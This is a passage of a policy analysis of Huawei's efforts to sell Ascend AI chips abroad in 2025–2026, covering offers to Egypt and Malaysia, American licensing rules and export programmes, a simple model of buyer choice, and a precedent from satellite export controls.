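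In an article for Brookings, Villasenor expects lock-in to come from phones, cars and factory equipment too. Huawei has sold many devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and future AI services will probably run partly on the device and partly in the data centre. He argues that if Huawei's AI chips were nearly as good as American ones, these devices would be a strong reason to build all-Huawei systems.

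A phone can use a service in any data centre over an ordinary internet connection, whatever chips the data centre contains. Having both devices and data centres would give Huawei a large advantage only if they worked together in ways that competitors couldn't match.

### What China has deployed abroad

By late August 2026 Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascends abroad without completing a confirmed deal.

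| Customer | Date | Offer or plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand | 2025 | Ascend 910Bs, in the low thousands | No confirmed sale |
| Malaysia | 2025 | About 3,000 Ascends | Government backed away |
| Latin America | June 2026 | Ascend 950s in Huawei's own cloud | Under study, no date |
| Egypt | August 2026 | 2,008 Ascends | No winner announced by late August |
| Malaysia | September 2026 | Ascend 910Cs, number unknown | Separate Chinese and American systems planned |

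Huawei had little to sell in 2025, as its offers in the Gulf show. Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* reports that the company offered the 910B, an older chip. The Next Web says this was because Huawei was making too few of the better 910Cs. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* reports that the Emirati organisations Huawei approached showed no interest, though Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority seemed more receptive.

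In Egypt, Huawei offered 1,408 chips of the newer Ascend 950 series for a training cloud, and 600 more chips, either 950s or 910Bs, for two inference clusters. If all of them are 950s, at half the speed of an H100, the order comes to

2,008 × 0.5 ≈ 1,000 H100-equivalents

That is about as much as 280 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, or four standard racks. The centres would serve the armed forces, surveillance and other public services, according to Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026). Four racks are very little for training, but they can serve many people in inference. If each of the 600 inference chips served as many people as an Ascend 910C did in Huawei's own test, which was 97, the two clusters could serve about 58,000 at once.

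Huawei's plans for Latin America are less advanced. The head of its cloud business there said the company was studying whether to deploy Ascend AI chips in the region but gave no timeline, because the Ascend 950 was still new even in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American.

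Chinese cloud companies already have a wide network through which they could offer Ascend chips. Alibaba and Huawei each sold cloud services from around 30 regions by 2025, including those in China. But a cloud region may provide only storage and ordinary computing. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large cluster of AI chips outside China.

Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, studied its own traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of the text in an average week between late 2024 and late 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads over roughly the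 same period, slightly more than American ones.

Both figures are a year old, and neither measures all use of AI. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, and a download may lead to one test or to a million users. Neither figure includes people who use ChatGPT or other chatbots directly. American companies have a far larger share of that use outside China. The figures do show that many developers choose Chinese models when switching is easy, but their share could fall just as easily if better American open models appeared.

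### Can China export chips while it is short at home?

Huawei can fill small orders. The Egyptian order would take about 0.13% of the 1.5 million Ascend chips the company is likely to make in 2026. DeepSeek's planned order for Inner Mongolia is 80 times as large.

Selling about 2,000 chips to Egypt would also cost Huawei little. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supplies. If Egypt paid an old price of, say, $20,000 per chip while Chinese customers would have paid $32,000, Huawei would give up about $24 million, less than a thousandth of its annual research and development spending. The Next Web notes that Huawei became the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment by starting with small deliveries to neglected markets.

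Large exports would take chips that Chinese developers need. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output would be 88,000 H100-equivalents, too few to fill one big American data centre. McGuire thought it unlikely that China would send scarce chips abroad, and noted that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Exporting 910Cs would also use up stockpiled foreign memory that Huawei can't easily replace.

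American chip sales meant to keep China dependent on Nvidia could help Huawei win customers elsewhere. McGuire warned that Chinese companies with plenty of Nvidia H200s would need fewer of Huawei's Ascends, so more could be exported. Fifty thousand H200s have the same total rated speed as 100,000 Ascend 950s, and that many Ascends would be enough for about 50 projects like Egypt's.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, a tenth of Huawei's output would be 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than the company's total production in 2026. Other countries would then have an alternative to Nvidia for large data centres as well as small ones. Nvidia would still be a much larger supplier, so China would be more likely to win particular countries than most of the world market.

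### The American offer

President Trump's main answer is the American AI Exports Program, which he established by executive order in 2025. It promotes "full-stack" packages, meaning everything a foreign buyer needs for an AI system. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to propose standing packages. US officials would then offer these to foreign buyers as what the program's website calls a "menu". Companies will also be able to form a group for a single deal.

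Approved groups get diplomatic support, priority in export licensing and access to federal finance. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* lists the Export-Import Bank and two other agencies as sources of support. Licensing priority may matter most, since a buyer can't use a cheap loan to buy chips that Washington won't license for export.

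In July 2026 the International Trade Administration (2026) said it had received 78 proposals for the programme, covering hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and industry-specific applications, but had not yet chosen among them. The Next Web reported in late August that the programme had produced no deals.

When US officials learned of Huawei's bid for an AI data center in Egypt, they had to start assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, none of which confirmed taking part. President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September to sign agreements on AI and technology transfer, according to theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) points out that an American bid would strengthen Egypt's bargaining position even if it failed.

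The United States has done much better in the Gulf, through direct agreements between governments. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes approvals from November 2025 that let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain buy up to 35,000 GB300s, among Nvidia's best Blackwell products. McGuire calculated that the Emirati purchase alone would equal half of a generous estimate of Huawei's 2025 output.

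His figure seems to count two processors in each GB300, as Nvidia's product name does. If the limit of 35,000 refers to single processors, it equals about 124,000 H100-equivalents, or a fifth of what Huawei made. On either count, one licence allowed at least a hundred times as much compute as Huawei offered Egypt. A planned campus in Abu Dhabi would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, more than twice what all the Ascends made in 2026 would need.

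CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* warns that much about the Emirati and Saudi partnerships is still uncertain, and proposes a common framework to replace one-off transactions. The Gulf is an unusually favourable case for the United States, because its governments can pay for enormous data centres and G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment to work with American companies. Egypt, by contrast, has much less money and has worked with Huawei for decades.

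Washington also discourages purchases of Huawei's chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology without a licence to make them. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) notes that the warning covered the Ascend 910C and that no government had yet openly defied it.

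### When licences send buyers to Huawei

The United States has two conflicting aims in these countries. It wants to sell so much American hardware that nobody needs Huawei's. David Sacks argued for this in 2025 and said the United States had limited time before Huawei caught up, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). The United States also wants to keep American chips from reaching Chinese users through third countries, which requires licences, checks and sometimes refusals.

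Egypt and about 40 other countries have needed American permission for AI chips since 2023. The November 2026 rule added five more, including Malaysia (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). IFP calls Brazil and Indonesia, two of the five, "swing states" with good reasons to balance the United States against China. It warns that such countries may see long-term American packages as coercive.

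A simple model shows when a licence requirement would drive a buyer away. Suppose Nvidia's chips do v times as much useful work per dollar as Huawei's. Let p be the chance that Washington licenses the Nvidia order and the chips arrive on time. Let q be the chance that Huawei delivers and the buyer avoids American penalties. A buyer who wants the most work for its money prefers Huawei if

q > p × v

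The table uses the price and utilisation assumptions from the earlier cost comparison. It shows how low the chance of getting Nvidia's chips must fall before Huawei becomes the better choice.

| Type of work | v | Huawei is better if p is below (q = 50%) | Huawei is better if p is below (q = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Ascends at 15% utilisation and Nvidia at 40% | 9 | 6% | 10% |
| Training, equal utilisation | 3.4 | 15% | 26% |
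| Inference limited by memory bandwidth | 1 | 50% | 90% |

A buyer that wants to train large models is better off waiting for Nvidia chips, even if an export licence is unlikely. For inference, even a modest risk that the licence will be refused can make Huawei attractive. Government projects often consist mainly of inference, so governments are more likely than AI developers to switch to Huawei.

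Licence requirements reduce p. The warning about Ascends reduces q, and Huawei's chip shortage also keeps q low for now, especially for large orders. As Chinese production grows, q will rise, and American companies will lose more customers under the same licence rule. Washington can offset this by raising p for trusted buyers, and priority licensing under the export programme could do that.

The model leaves out buyers that care about independence as well as cost. A government may accept worse chips to avoid relying on one supplier, or buy from both countries so that neither can cut it off completely.

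### Malaysia's two systems

Malaysia has faced all of these pressures over the past two years. In May 2025 its government announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips, then distanced itself from the project when the White House objected. By September 2026 it was leaning towards Huawei again. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) called this a potential "major victory" for Chinese AI technology. The Ascend 910C, the chip under discussion, was one Washington had specifically warned against.

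One person familiar with the discussions said Malaysia's government regarded the choice of chips for its AI project as purely commercial (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). Price alone would be a surprising reason to choose Huawei's Ascend chips for training, but it could be a good one for inference.

The United States then used pressure and money. In late October, Rubio called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to ask that American companies have a part in the project. The Commerce Department announced the new licence requirement on 16 November. Three days later, the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that the United States had offered $50 million towards Malaysia's national AI cloud, about a tenth of the project's budget.

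Anwar said Malaysia would respect conditions that Washington placed on American companies but would keep working with Chinese ones. He also expected foreign investors to pay for any help they wanted with protecting their supply chains. "You pay. We are getting smart as a business," he said in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026).

On 9 December, Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026) reported that Malaysia was preparing two national systems, one with American technology and the other with Chinese. The plan could still change, and the report doesn't specify how the two systems would share the budget.

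The November rule can't have first turned Malaysia towards Huawei, because the government was already leaning that way in September. It may have expected tighter rules, but its plan for a Huawei system in 2025 shows that it was interested even earlier. American pressure seems to have won American companies a place in a project that Huawei might otherwise have had to itself. But that pressure is less effective than it was in 2025, when American objections were enough to make Malaysia back away from Huawei. In 2026 China still got a system of its own, despite a call from the secretary of state, a licence rule and $50 million.

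Whether this is a good result for Washington depends on its goals. If Huawei's project in Malaysia had 3,000 Ascend 910Cs, the number discussed in 2025, it would contain about 2,300 H100-equivalents. The unexplained server trade between Malaysia and China in 2024 and 2025 could have carried about 180,000. A licence rule that stopped even a twentieth of such a flow would keep more compute from China than the whole Huawei project would contain. Every Ascend that Huawei sends to Malaysia is also one that a Chinese developer can't use.

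If the aim is to slow China, then stricter checks are well worth losing part of the Malaysian project. But those checks work well only if the Malaysian authorities cooperate. In June 2026 their customs service seized a $13 million shipment of chips that was about to leave the country again. A government that resents the licence rule might put less effort into such seizures.

The Chinese system matters much more to the aim of spreading American technology than its size suggests. It would give Huawei a public foreign customer, experience running Ascend chips abroad, and work for the developers it plans to train. Other governments could also copy Malaysia and use each side's offer to get a better one from the other.

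### The satellite precedent

American satellite makers went through a similar dispute after 1999. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying an American-built satellite, and engineers from two American companies helped investigate. Members of Congress feared that their help had improved Chinese missiles. From March 1999, a new law treated commercial satellites as munitions, and the State Department took over their licensing from the Commerce Department. A foreign satellite with even one controlled American part then needed American permission for export or for launch in China.

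The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without controlled American parts. Customers could launch them cheaply on Chinese rockets, and several did from the mid-2000s. American companies' share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the mid-2000s.

There is disagreement about how much of that fall the controls caused. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year. A 2007 US government survey of the industry found lost foreign sales of about $600 million a year, less than a third as much. Demand for satellites had also collapsed with the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, and European manufacturers had become stronger competitors. Only around 20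 large commercial satellites were ordered in a typical year, so one contract could change a company's market share by five percentage points.

In 2013 Thales Alenia Space gave up its line of European satellites after learning that some of the American components it had believed were free of export controls were in fact controlled. By then Congress had allowed the government to relax the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department licensing in 2014, though the ban on exports to China stayed in place.

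Huawei is in a weaker position than Alcatel was, because Alcatel could already build satellites about as good as American ones. But American satellite makers lost customers mostly to an ally, while a government that gives up on Nvidia may buy from China itself. The legal basis for Washington's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips is the American technology used to make them, so the warning would lose that basis if the chips were made entirely with Chinese machines and software.
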